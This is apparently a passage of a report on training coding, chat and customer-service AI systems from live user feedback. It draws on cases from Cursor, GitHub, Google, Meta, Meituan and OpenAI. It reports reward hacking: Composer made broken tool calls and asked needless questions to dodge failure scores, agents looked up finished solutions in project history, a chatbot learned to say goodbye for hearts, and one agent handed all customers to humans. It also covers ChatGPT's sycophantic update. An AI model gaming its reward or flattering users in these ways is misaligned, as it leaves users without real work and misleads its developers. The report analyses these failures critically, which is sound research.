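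Tab gets no feedback when it doesn't make a suggestion, so it needs some of the random exploration described earlier to learn when it should have made one. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), assuming they worked as much as before. If the old rate was 30%, programmers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 70. For the same work, the new model would make 79 suggestions, and programmers would accept about 30 and reject about 49. The benefit was mainly fewer interruptions. Cursor did not publish the details of the comparison, and an acceptance doesn't show that the code worked.

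Tab avoids most of the problems in the theory sections. Behdin and colleagues describe its task as a single-step one, so there is no credit to divide among actions, and feedback arrives before it can go out of date. The main remaining difficulty is noise, which Tab can average out over 400 million requests a day, but few others have that much traffic. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source imitation of Tab's training that would count a suggestion as accepted if the user pressed Tab within 10 seconds. The team lacked enough users, so a language model scored the suggestions instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but this shows only that it learned to produce suggestions that the language model scored higher.

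### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a harder job than Tab because it may edit several files and run many commands before the user reacts. Most of its training takes place in sandboxes, where Cursor also penalises bad habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a further stage that uses real users' reactions. Each cycle has five steps:

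1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The trainer calculates a change to all the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of automatic tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, to detect serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

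The whole process takes about five hours. Even with fresh data the rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch. The tests in step 4 can catch a version that has become worse at fixing bugs, but not one whose code will cause problems a month later.

Cursor reports that in A/B testing for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test, the confidence intervals, the original rates, or how long an edit had to last to count as persisting.

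Chance is probably not the main concern with Cursor's result. If 10% of messages initially expressed dissatisfaction, detecting a 3.13% relative fall would take about 142,000 messages in each group by the earlier formula. Cursor probably has that many, although messages from the same person are not independent. Still, a margin of error can change how a result looks. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that a new system raised accepted suggestions by 4.43%, with a margin of error of 7.41 points either way, so acceptances may have fallen. GitHub ran A/B tests on 24 candidate models before choosing its final versions, and picking the best of many results tends to exaggerate the improvement. Cursor doesn't say how many versions it tried.

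A larger gap is that there is no comparison of live training with more sandbox training. The results suggest that live training improved Composer's early measures, but sandbox training with the same computing power might have improved them as much. The faster responses may also have prevented some complaints, regardless of the quality of the code.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer acts through *tool calls*, which are structured requests for actions such as reading a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding a negative reward.

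The policy gradient can produce this behaviour without rewarding a broken call. Suppose on some hard task Composer makes a genuine attempt 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time. The genuine attempts mostly fail, so training makes them less probable. The two probabilities must add to 100%, so if genuine attempts fall to 80%, broken calls rise to 20%. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

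Composer also learned to ask needless questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some requests do need clarifying, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, though it has not published the new formula.

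A reward of 0 for doing nothing suits Tab, because a programmer who is typing loses little when no suggestion appears. That reward was too high for Composer, where an unnecessary question wastes the time of a developer who asked for a bug fix.

The needless questions could even have raised the share of edits that persist, one of the measures in Cursor's A/B test. Suppose users make 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones, and the agent answers each with one edit. If 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the hard ones persist, 74 of 100 edits persist. If the agent instead answers half of the hard requests with a question, 64 of 80 edits persist. The rate rises from 74% to 80%, although users get ten fewer lasting edits. A rise in persistence is therefore hard to interpret without the number of edits.

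### Whether real users make hacking harder

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it easier to catch. In a sandbox, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users complain when their work isn't done, and their complaints alert developers to the hack.

Cursor's examples support this only in part. The reward ignored the broken calls and did not penalise the missing edits, so users' reactions did not correct either hack through the reward. Engineers had to change the rules, as they do in sandboxes. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes agents that searched a project's history for the finished solution to a test problem. The fix was to remove the history before each run.

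Live use produces evidence that a sandbox lacks, such as complaints and cancelled subscriptions, which may reveal a hack that the reward doesn't detect. This should work well for failures that users notice quickly, but it works badly for the hidden faults discussed earlier, which developers may not notice for weeks. Jackson and colleagues say that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward truly captures what users want, but that condition is in dispute. Live hacking also harms paying customers, who have to put up with the broken calls while engineers look for the cause.

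### Accepted, kept and submitted

An early measure can miss a lot, as GitHub found with Copilot. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate. It came to think that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so it also began to optimise the number of characters that users accept and keep. Counting characters can instead favour long suggestions. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning rewarded the quality, relevance and helpfulness of the code, but it produced overlong completions with too many comments, so GitHub had to penalise unnecessary commentary.

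For its 2026 tests, GitHub trained a single model to replace a pair of models, using a language model's grades as the reward, and then tried it on real users. The number of accepted suggestions rose by 2.9%, well within the margin of error. But the number of accepted characters still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13.3%, and the number still in place after five minutes fell by 11.6%. Both drops were statistically significant, and acceptance counts alone would not have been enough to detect them. The drops may have occurred because users accepted shorter suggestions, rather than because they deleted more.

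Users' reactions depend on the editor as well as the model. When GitHub stopped showing ignored suggestions again in another form, without changing the model, users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions. If a company made such a change while training on dismissals, the rewards would improve for a reason unrelated to the model's choices.

Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, compared ordinary Gemini with a version customised for Google's codebase. In September 2025, they randomly assigned 29,000 developers to one of the two models without telling them which, and analysed seven working days of use. Most of that use was as a coding agent.

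| Measure | Change with the customised model |
|---|---|
| Blocks of suggested code that developers accepted | +4.5% |
| Code changes submitted with the agent's help | +11% to +14% |
| Accepted code that survived into the submitted change | +16.8% |

The survival rate covers only code that developers had already accepted, so the gains in acceptance and survival multiply. Together they raised the share of suggested code that reached a submitted change by about 22% (1.045 × 1.168 = 1.22). The acceptance rate rose by only 4.5%, about a fifth of that gain. An early measure can therefore understate an improvement as well as hide a problem.

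"Survival" in this test means lasting until the developer submitted the change, much earlier than the weeks or months after merging discussed at the start of this report. Some developers in the control group complained that quality had dropped and looked for ways to get the customised model back. They had apparently been using it before the test, so part of the difference may come from losing a familiar tool.

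### What Google's model learned from

Google's result is good evidence for measuring late outcomes, but Kini and colleagues did not use survival as a reward. They trained Gemini on about a trillion tokens of Google's engineering records, then fine-tuned it on reviewed examples, some of which came from logs of what developers had accepted, rejected or rewritten.

Outcomes still shaped the training data. One set of examples pairs a reviewer's comment with the edit that resolved it. Another pairs a developer's failed build with a later successful one and treats the changes in between as the repair. The model learned to imitate successful work, most of it done by people. This avoids waiting for feedback on the model's own code, but it doesn't correct mistakes that only the model makes.

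The training also caused catastrophic forgetting. When Google continued training from a finished Gemini model, the model's score on competitive programming problems fell from 16.6% to 1.3%. Starting from an earlier point in Gemini's training and mixing in some of the original data raised the score to 12.0%.

### Learning from developers' replies

*The Verification Horizon* describes a way to use developers' reactions to an agent after the fact. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 records of senior engineers working with a coding assistant. A language model labelled each reply as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous work. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers usually pointed out mistakes but moved on without comment when things went well.

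The team first trained a model to imitate all the recorded work, and it scored an average of 41.8% on three sets of software problems. Leaving out the work that drew negative replies lowered the score to 37.2%, while giving that work a weight of 0.8 raised the score to 44.4%. Work that annoys a user evidently still contains many useful steps, which the model can't learn from if the trainer deletes it.

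The best method used the replies to change the direction of learning. For each stretch of work S that drew a clear reaction, it calculates

$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here y is the agent's recorded output, x is what came before it, and π_ref is the model before this training. The sum measures how much more probable the new model makes that stretch of work. Training raises the sum after a positive reply and lowers it after a negative one, with less effect once the change is large. The model learns to imitate work that drew a neutral reply. The model trained this way scored 28.1% on an internal benchmark of software tasks, compared with 14.8% for plain imitation. The Qwen Team tested the models on benchmarks rather than with the engineers, so the results do not show whether users became less annoyed.

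Tencent's Echo, which imitates the code programmers end up with, shows that useful training doesn't always need as many requests as Tab receives. Dong and colleagues' product had about 10,000 daily users making 273 requests each, or roughly 2.7 million requests a day, less than 1% of Tab's. In a test on Python, the model's suggestions generally came closer to real code as the number of training examples grew from 30,000 to 200,000. A corrected piece of code contains far more information than a record that someone accepted a suggestion, which may explain why so few examples were enough.

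### Merging and survival as rewards

These systems observe different points on the way from a suggestion to working software.

| System | What it observes | When | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Seconds | Reward |
| Composer | Users' responses to the agent and its edits | Usually within an hour | Reward and A/B tests |
| Tencent's Echo | Code left in place | Minutes to hours | Examples to imitate |
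| Qwen's coding model | Developers' replies | The next message | Training on old records |
| GitHub Copilot | Characters kept | 30 seconds and 5 minutes | A/B tests |
| Customised Gemini | Code in submitted changes | Within seven working days | A/B test |

None of these companies reports rewarding a model when its code is merged, released or still in place months later. Merging is the most practical of these three signals. It usually involves a second person's judgement, and if a merge took a day, the signal would arrive only about five Composer versions late. But it gives only one yes-or-no result for a whole task, and it doesn't show how much work the reviewer had to do first.

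Two solutions can pass the same tests even though one is needlessly complex or changes code outside the request. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) addresses this in a sandbox by having a judge agent inspect and rank the solutions that pass, so that training gives more credit to the better ones. Compared with a plain pass-or-fail reward, this made training more stable and raised later scores on one benchmark, DeepSWE, while the agent used fewer turns. The judge only predicts what a reviewer would want, but a company with merge records could check those predictions against real reviews.

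Code survival is harder to use as a reward. A line may survive because it is good or because nobody has opened the file since. Rewarding each surviving line would also encourage long code. Among lines that were changed, the median time to the change was about 40 days, by which point Composer would be almost 200 versions further on. Survival may be more useful for checking, every few months, whether a faster reward still favours code that lasts.

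Companies are getting better at observing these late outcomes. In September 2026, Cursor released Rollouts, a bot that follows a change from the pull request into production and flags regressions (Lalkaka, *Bots for the last mile*). Records from such a bot could connect an agent's edit to a failure that appears only in use, although other changes released at the same time might have caused the failure.

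### Rarer verdicts on longer tasks

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours, with users checking in only occasionally. They think feedback will then become less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

Clearer verdicts would help, but the loss of data could easily outweigh the gain. Suppose tasks become ten times as long and users give a tenth as many verdicts. By the variance formula given earlier, the gradient from each verdict has ten times the variance. Averaging over a tenth as many verdicts adds another factor of ten, so the variance of the update grows a hundredfold. If one verdict in five had been wrong at random, removing all the errors would cut the data needed by a factor of only about 2.8. Users who run many agents at once would give more verdicts, but might check each result less carefully.

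Longer attempts also make credit assignment harder, which Robinson gives as a reason for the text hints that Cursor adds during sandbox training.

User feedback can also affect the weights less directly. In Robinson's account, Cursor sorts ratings and comments by the weakness they reveal, and uses them along with A/B tests to design new evaluations and harder training problems. The model then practises those problems in a sandbox, where it can make many attempts and have them scored by tests. One complaint can thus lead to thousands of attempts at similar tasks, without the need for thousands of complaints. However, people or other models must first work out what went wrong and write a test that detects it.

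Cursor has trained its newer models on live work at a larger scale. The Decoder reported that SpaceX has bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens that include real exchanges between developers and agents. Cursor says the later Grok 4.7 had a longer training run on harder tasks that take several hours. Training on recorded exchanges can teach a model how developers and agents work together even when nobody knows how the work turned out, but it cannot by itself teach the model which of two plausible changes would have caused fewer problems after release.

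## Customer service and chat systems trained on user reactions

A bad chatbot conversation seldom leaves evidence like the error message or broken build that can help developers find a fault in released code. Companies that run chatbots therefore look to users' reactions, such as an emoji, a rating or a request to speak to a person. Some have used these reactions as training rewards. Meituan decided against this for its food-delivery agent, which learns from diagnosed mistakes instead.

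### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a message with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they first trained a smaller model to predict the chance that a message would get one, then used the prediction as a reward. The smaller model learned from 100,000 messages with a heart and 900,000 without. Messages without a heart counted as failures, although users can like a message without reacting to it.

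The predictions worked well for comparing chatbots. Across ten versions not trained on hearts, the average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live A/B tests. Han and colleagues then trained three versions with a reward that combined hearts, helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million requests from randomly assigned users.

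| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score, which comes from a model trained on annotators' judgements, fell as hearts rose. People often react with a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one, and the chatbot learned to end conversations. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

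Jackson and colleagues expect real users to expose reward hacking, because users complain when their work isn't done. In Meta's test, the model's hack was to say farewell, and real users gave more hearts as the hack increased, though many of those hearts may have been for a more cheerful tone. A farewell is little trouble to the user, and in a casual chat there may be no unfinished work to complain about.

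Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were associated with retention. People who marked a 10-percentage-point larger share of messages with hearts on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But the strongest training raised hearts only from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, a rise that small would increase the odds by only about 0.02%. The association may also exist just because people who were enthusiastic from the start gave more hearts and were more likely to stay.

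A heart at the end of a conversation can also reflect an earlier reply. Han and colleagues tested part of this problem by taking an existing set of paired answers and training a reward model on single answers marked good or bad. Its accuracy was only about 3% lower than that of a model trained on direct comparisons. However, every mark referred to the final answer, so the test did not include praise for an earlier one.

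### Engagement with AI characters

Another team at Meta used reactions more cautiously. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their goal was to raise two measures of engagement:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar Y_i \qquad\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}(S_i > 0)}$$

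Ȳ_i is the share of periods in the test week in which user i engaged with the characters, and S_i is that user's total engagement. Depth is therefore an average over only the people who engaged, which can make it misleading. Suppose 40 people send 400 messages, an average of 10 each. If a new version attracts ten more people who send two messages each, depth falls to 8.4, even though the original 40 send as many messages as before.

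Most of the reward came from a preference model, which learned from annotators' choices between pairs of replies. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They kept only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up, which gave the most consistent results. Both agreed closely with the preference model. This agreement is reassuring, but it means the two signals added little to the annotators' choices.

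Even these two signals only helped to choose training examples. A model writes several replies to a real user's message, the trainer keeps the one with the best score, and the next version learns to imitate it. A flawed score can then do limited harm, because it only selects among replies that an existing model already writes. Reinforcement learning can push a model towards more and more extreme replies. Nie and colleagues found four reasons not to use the predicted reactions in that way:

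- Users often ignored a clarifying question but gave the final answer a thumbs-up, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, which rewards the kind of flattery that OpenAI found in a version of ChatGPT.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, attract a different mix of praise and criticism from others, so the predictor could score the topic instead of the reply.
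- A user who was already pleased was more likely to react well to the next reply, whatever its quality.

Clarifying questions pose a small credit assignment problem, because users give the thumbs-up to the good answer but not to the question that made it possible.

After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight versions raised engagement. V11 increased engagement breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, while V14 increased breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

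V12 was the exception. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored V12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. A reward model trained on internal testers' conversations scored them higher in only 43.7%. In the live test, breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. New casual users probably don't explain the fall in depth, since breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues concluded that V12 had exploited errors in the first reward model. They now keep the share of comparisons that a new version wins below 65%, and ideally near 60%. One failure is weak evidence for an exact limit, but the disagreement between the two reward models was a warning sign that the team could have seen before release.

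The project also provides evidence that fresh data matter. Nie and colleagues trained one copy of the same starting model on recent conversations and another on conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the copy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to late September 2024 matched annotators' choices 72.5% of the time on September's data but only 57.2% on October's (chance is 50%). Training on the October data raised accuracy on that month's data to 72.1%.

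More engagement doesn't necessarily mean more benefit. A long conversation could comfort a lonely person, or keep them from calling a friend. Nie and colleagues describe well-being as one focus of the product, but they report neither measurements of it nor whether users later regretted the time they spent. The seven-day tests could also miss slower harm, since the drop in activity in the Facebook experiment described earlier took far longer than a week to appear. The tests also don't isolate the effect of users' reactions, because annotators supplied most of the reward and some versions added features such as image generation.

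### Closed conversations and solved problems

A support company can count the problems its agent resolves without human help, which is a more concrete measure than reactions such as hearts. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charges $0.99 for each resolution. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom had trained a model called Fin Apex 1.0 using reinforcement learning based on real resolutions. The model resolved 73.1% of customers' issues, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4. Intercom's agent handles about two million conversations a week, so a two-point difference would amount to about 40,000 more resolutions a week.

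According to Fin's product page, the next version, Apex 2.0, produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than the first. Training on outcomes is meant to produce results like these. However, VentureBeat's report doesn't explain how Intercom calculates the reward or decides that a problem is resolved. Intercom also trained on years of customer-service data, so it is unclear how much the outcomes contributed.

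The definition matters because an agent rewarded for every conversation that ends without involving human staff could raise its score by making staff harder to reach.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, recognise this problem. Their company, T-Tech, uses an agent to answer questions about a referral programme. They count how many conversations close without a human operator, but also how many customers contact the company again within 48 hours.

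Neither number serves as a reward. T-Tech instead trains the agent on what human operators told past customers. Operators can see records that the agent can't, and only 74.8% of their factual claims had full support in the agent's own sources. An agent that imitated the operators would therefore learn to state things it could not know. The main part of the reward is

$$p\,(0.3 + 0.7\,c)$$

where p is the share of the agent's claims that the evidence it looked up supports. The coverage c is the share of the operator's verified claims that the agent's answer includes, adjusted for whether it meets the customer's need. An answer with full support scores 1 if it covers everything and 0.3 if it covers none of the operator's points. If evidence supports only half of its claims, it can score at most 0.5, however complete it is.

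In an A/B test with about 17,500 conversations per group, T-Tech compared the new agent with its older scripted bot. The agent closed 80.8% of conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3% for the bot, and had a lower rate of repeat contacts (28.9% compared with 34.1%). The lower repeat rate suggests that the agent was not just making customers give up, although some who gave up may never have written again.

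The tools and reference documents also changed, so the test doesn't show that training caused the improvement. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.5 closed 85.2% of conversations without T-Tech's training, slightly more than the trained model's 84.4%. Training brought a smaller model, which T-Tech could run itself, close to the same level.

The same trial suggests that judging support agents by how helpful their answers look can be misleading. One candidate had an extra reward for matching the style and content of operators' standard answers. It won 74.2% of the offline comparisons that had a winner, but closed 78.6% of live conversations, compared with 84.4% for the other candidate.

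T-Tech also used experts' criticism. Assessors reviewed 674 of the agent's answers and found recurring mistakes, such as confusing the person who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. The researchers turned these into automatic checks and penalised answers that failed them. The share of answers that made unsupported claims or broke rules fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the share that met the customer's need rose by 10 percentage points.

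### How Meituan diagnoses a bad conversation

Meituan's CARE system relies much more heavily on diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues decided against using satisfaction as a reward because ratings are rare, come only at the end of a conversation, and also reflect late couriers and bad food. Rewards that a program can compute, such as one for correctly formatted commands, have little to do with satisfaction, and a model can learn to exploit an AI judge.

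Meituan wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with a cheaper model of 31 billion weights. It first trained the smaller model to imitate recorded conversations. The share of simulated cases the model handled correctly rose from 79.0% to 93.0%, but the share of conversations with a confirmed mistake also rose, from 5.59% to 6.42%. From then on, the model served some of the customers and learned from its own failures in repeated rounds:

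1. An outside frontier model inspects live conversations around the clock without seeing which model handled them. A separate review must confirm each mistake. Customer frustration or a low rating is not enough.
2. The outside model works out what caused the mistake, where possible by replaying the conversation with a different model, set of instructions or tool. Engineers repair faulty tools and instructions, and only the model's own mistakes go into training.
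3. CARE cuts the conversation off just before the model's first wrong decision. The outside model writes the smallest correction that would fix it, and an independent verifier checks the result.
4. The model writes a new reply at that point. A frozen copy of the same model, which has read the diagnosis and the correction, acts as its teacher in the self-distillation described earlier.
5. The new version takes a simulated test, and the inspection procedure examines the resulting conversations. If its combined score is at least as high as the current version's, Meituan compares it with GPT-5.4 on real customers, and a person decides whether to release it.

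A conversation from Saudi Arabia in August 2026 illustrates the first two steps. A customer had paid for an order that the restaurant never confirmed. The system suggested an old order from a different restaurant, and the customer named the right one, but the agent looked up the old order and replied that it had been delivered. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the mistake but displayed the old order again. The customer clicked to confirm it, and the agent passed them to a human without having checked the right order.

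A low rating would have penalised the whole conversation. Inspection traced the first mistake to the point where the agent reported on the old order, but the cause remained unclear because the tool that identifies orders had also returned the wrong one three times. Jiang and colleagues don't report whether the agent or the tool was judged to be at fault. The cause matters because, if the tool was at fault, training would teach the agent to work around a problem that engineers should fix. If the agent was at fault, a suitable correction might be to ask the customer to select the right order.

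A correction can use only what the model could have known at the time. Suppose a tool shows that the courier has not collected the food, and the agent says the restaurant is still cooking it. The correction can remove that claim, but it can't add the true reason if that emerged later, because the model would then learn to guess.

CARE also accounts for changing rules by including in each training example the refund policy that applied on the day. The correction must follow that policy, so the model should learn to follow whatever policy it is given instead of memorising one that will soon be out of date. Jiang and colleagues have not yet measured whether mixing policies helps.

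### Five rounds of corrections

The table shows the results from July to October 2026. The first two columns of results come from the same 559 simulated cases. The last column compares the share of four- and five-star ratings with GPT-5.4's over the same days.

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Conversations with a confirmed mistake | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 points |
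| Round 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 points |
| Round 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 points |
| Round 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 points |
| Round 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 points |
| Round 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | – |

The final model made a confirmed mistake in 11 of the 559 conversations, compared with about 26 for GPT-5.4, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first and last rounds, though. The same inspection procedure chose the training examples and scored the test. It used different conversations for each, but any kind of mistake it tends to miss would be absent from both the training examples and the test results.

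Satisfaction is a more independent test because the model never trained on it, so a rise is harder to explain as reward hacking than the extra hearts at Meta were. But there were few ratings. Jiang and colleagues report a final difference of 1.7 points with a p-value of 0.47, which implies that the model could be anywhere from about 3 points worse than GPT-5.4 to 6 points better. The evidence suggests that the two models satisfy customers about equally, with a 70.5% lower cost per order if the new model handles all the traffic. The typical reply also arrived 28% sooner, which may have improved ratings regardless of the reply's content.

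In round 1, both simulated scores improved, but the satisfaction gap widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points. With so few ratings, this could be chance, or the simulated cases may have left out something that mattered to customers, which is why Meituan needs the live comparison.

Jiang and colleagues also tested other ways to learn from the same corrections, starting from the round 4 model. Training the model to imitate the corrections directly made it issue commands without stopping, so they abandoned that version. Preference training, which makes the correction more probable than the original mistake, taught the model to hand customers to a human in its first reply. That model passed 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for self-distillation.

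The model from preference training would have looked better if judged only by its mistake rate, which was 1.88% against 1.97%. But an agent that hands every customer to a human has few chances to make a mistake. Cursor's Composer similarly avoided bad scores by asking needless questions. Rewarding an agent for closing conversations without a human would encourage it to hand over too few, so a company needs to measure both mistakes and completed work.

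The comparison is strong evidence that self-distillation can learn from a small set of corrections, only 280 in the last round, without ruining the model. It is weaker evidence against the alternatives in general, because all the methods had the same training budget and gentler settings might have prevented their collapse. The comparison also left out reinforcement learning on satisfaction, so it cannot show whether Meituan was right to reject that method.

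CARE relies on an outside frontier model, although Jiang and colleagues call it "recursive self-improvement". The model being trained supplies the failures and acts as its own teacher, while the outside model finds the mistakes, traces their causes and writes the corrections. Some of the progress may therefore come from passing on a stronger model's judgement. Jiang and colleagues deliberately keep inspection separate because a model that judged its own work could reinforce its own errors. They have not reported how often the outside model identifies the right cause.

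### Rewarding reactions or correcting mistakes

As with code, a correction provides far more information than a reaction. At one heart per thousand messages, Meta needed about 100 million messages to collect the 100,000 hearts in its training data. Each heart showed only that a user had liked something, while each of Meituan's 280 corrections identified a wrong decision and supplied a better one. Such corrections largely avoid the credit assignment problem if the diagnosis is right, but the company has to pay for an inspection, a review and a verified correction.

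Inspectors can also only correct mistakes they recognise. Meituan's written procedures define the right action in many situations, but nobody has a rulebook for a good conversation with an AI character. Even in customer service, the procedures may allow either a refund or a phone call, and only customers' reactions can show which they prefer. If the refund policy itself drives customers away, inspectors will still find no mistake in an agent that follows it.

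A company could therefore combine the two approaches, using corrections to fix clear mistakes and the random choice among a few offers described earlier to learn which ones satisfy customers. It could keep later outcomes, such as repeat contacts and future orders, out of the reward and use them to test each new version. To find out which approach improves a model more, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on predicted ratings and another on corrections, then count how many of each copy's customers were still ordering months later. None of these companies has reported such a test.

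## What happens when a model is trained to please its users

Meta's chatbot earned hearts partly by saying goodbye, which did users little harm. *Sycophancy* also wins approval but can do more harm. It means agreeing with or flattering users when an honest answer would correct or question them. Users often rate sycophantic answers highly because they don't recognise the sycophancy, so collecting more ratings, or collecting them sooner, doesn't solve the problem.

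### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made a model more sycophantic. The update included fresher data, changes involving memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

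A simplified reward shows how harmless changes can combine badly:

$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If w is 25%, the frank answer still scores 0.10 higher overall. Now suppose another change cuts the frank answer's lead on the main reward to 0.1. Without the thumbs reward, the frank answer would still score higher, but with both changes the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher.

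OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A/B tests count thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and usage, so they missed much the same things as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' positive reactions over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

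The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases if the model behaves badly, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates.

### What the incident shows about cause

The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the sycophancy, but it doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have to retrain the combined version several times, leaving out a different change each time. It has published no such comparison and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

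OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, called that post "relatively thin" and likened OpenAI's later, fuller account to a good report on a service outage. However, the fuller account still relies on evidence OpenAI chose, and outsiders cannot rerun the training to check it.

Other research suggests that ratings are only part of the explanation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But these models learned from fixed sets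 of preferences, not from ratings by live users, so the result does not rule out OpenAI's explanation.

Who gives the ratings also matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared preferred answers with rejected ones in three datasets. One came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. When users there made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, they preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In a dataset from annotators in five countries, the difference was −2.3 points. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are more like the Chatbot Arena votes, because they come from people using the product.

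In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show how both earlier training and ratings could contribute. They study an idealised form of training that multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential function of its reward. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief earns Δ more than every answer that corrects it. If the model agreed with probability p before training, the probability afterwards is

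$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}$$

where β is the strength of the optimisation. If p is 20% and Δ is 1, the model agrees 40% of the time when β is 1 and 83% when β is 3. If correcting the user earns more, so that Δ is −1, agreement falls to 8% when β is 1. Earlier training therefore supplies the sycophantic answers, and the reward determines whether they become more or less common.

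### Approval now and benefit later

A rating given at the end of a conversation reflects what the user expects to happen, and the model's answer has just influenced that expectation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, make this distinction formally. In simplified notation,

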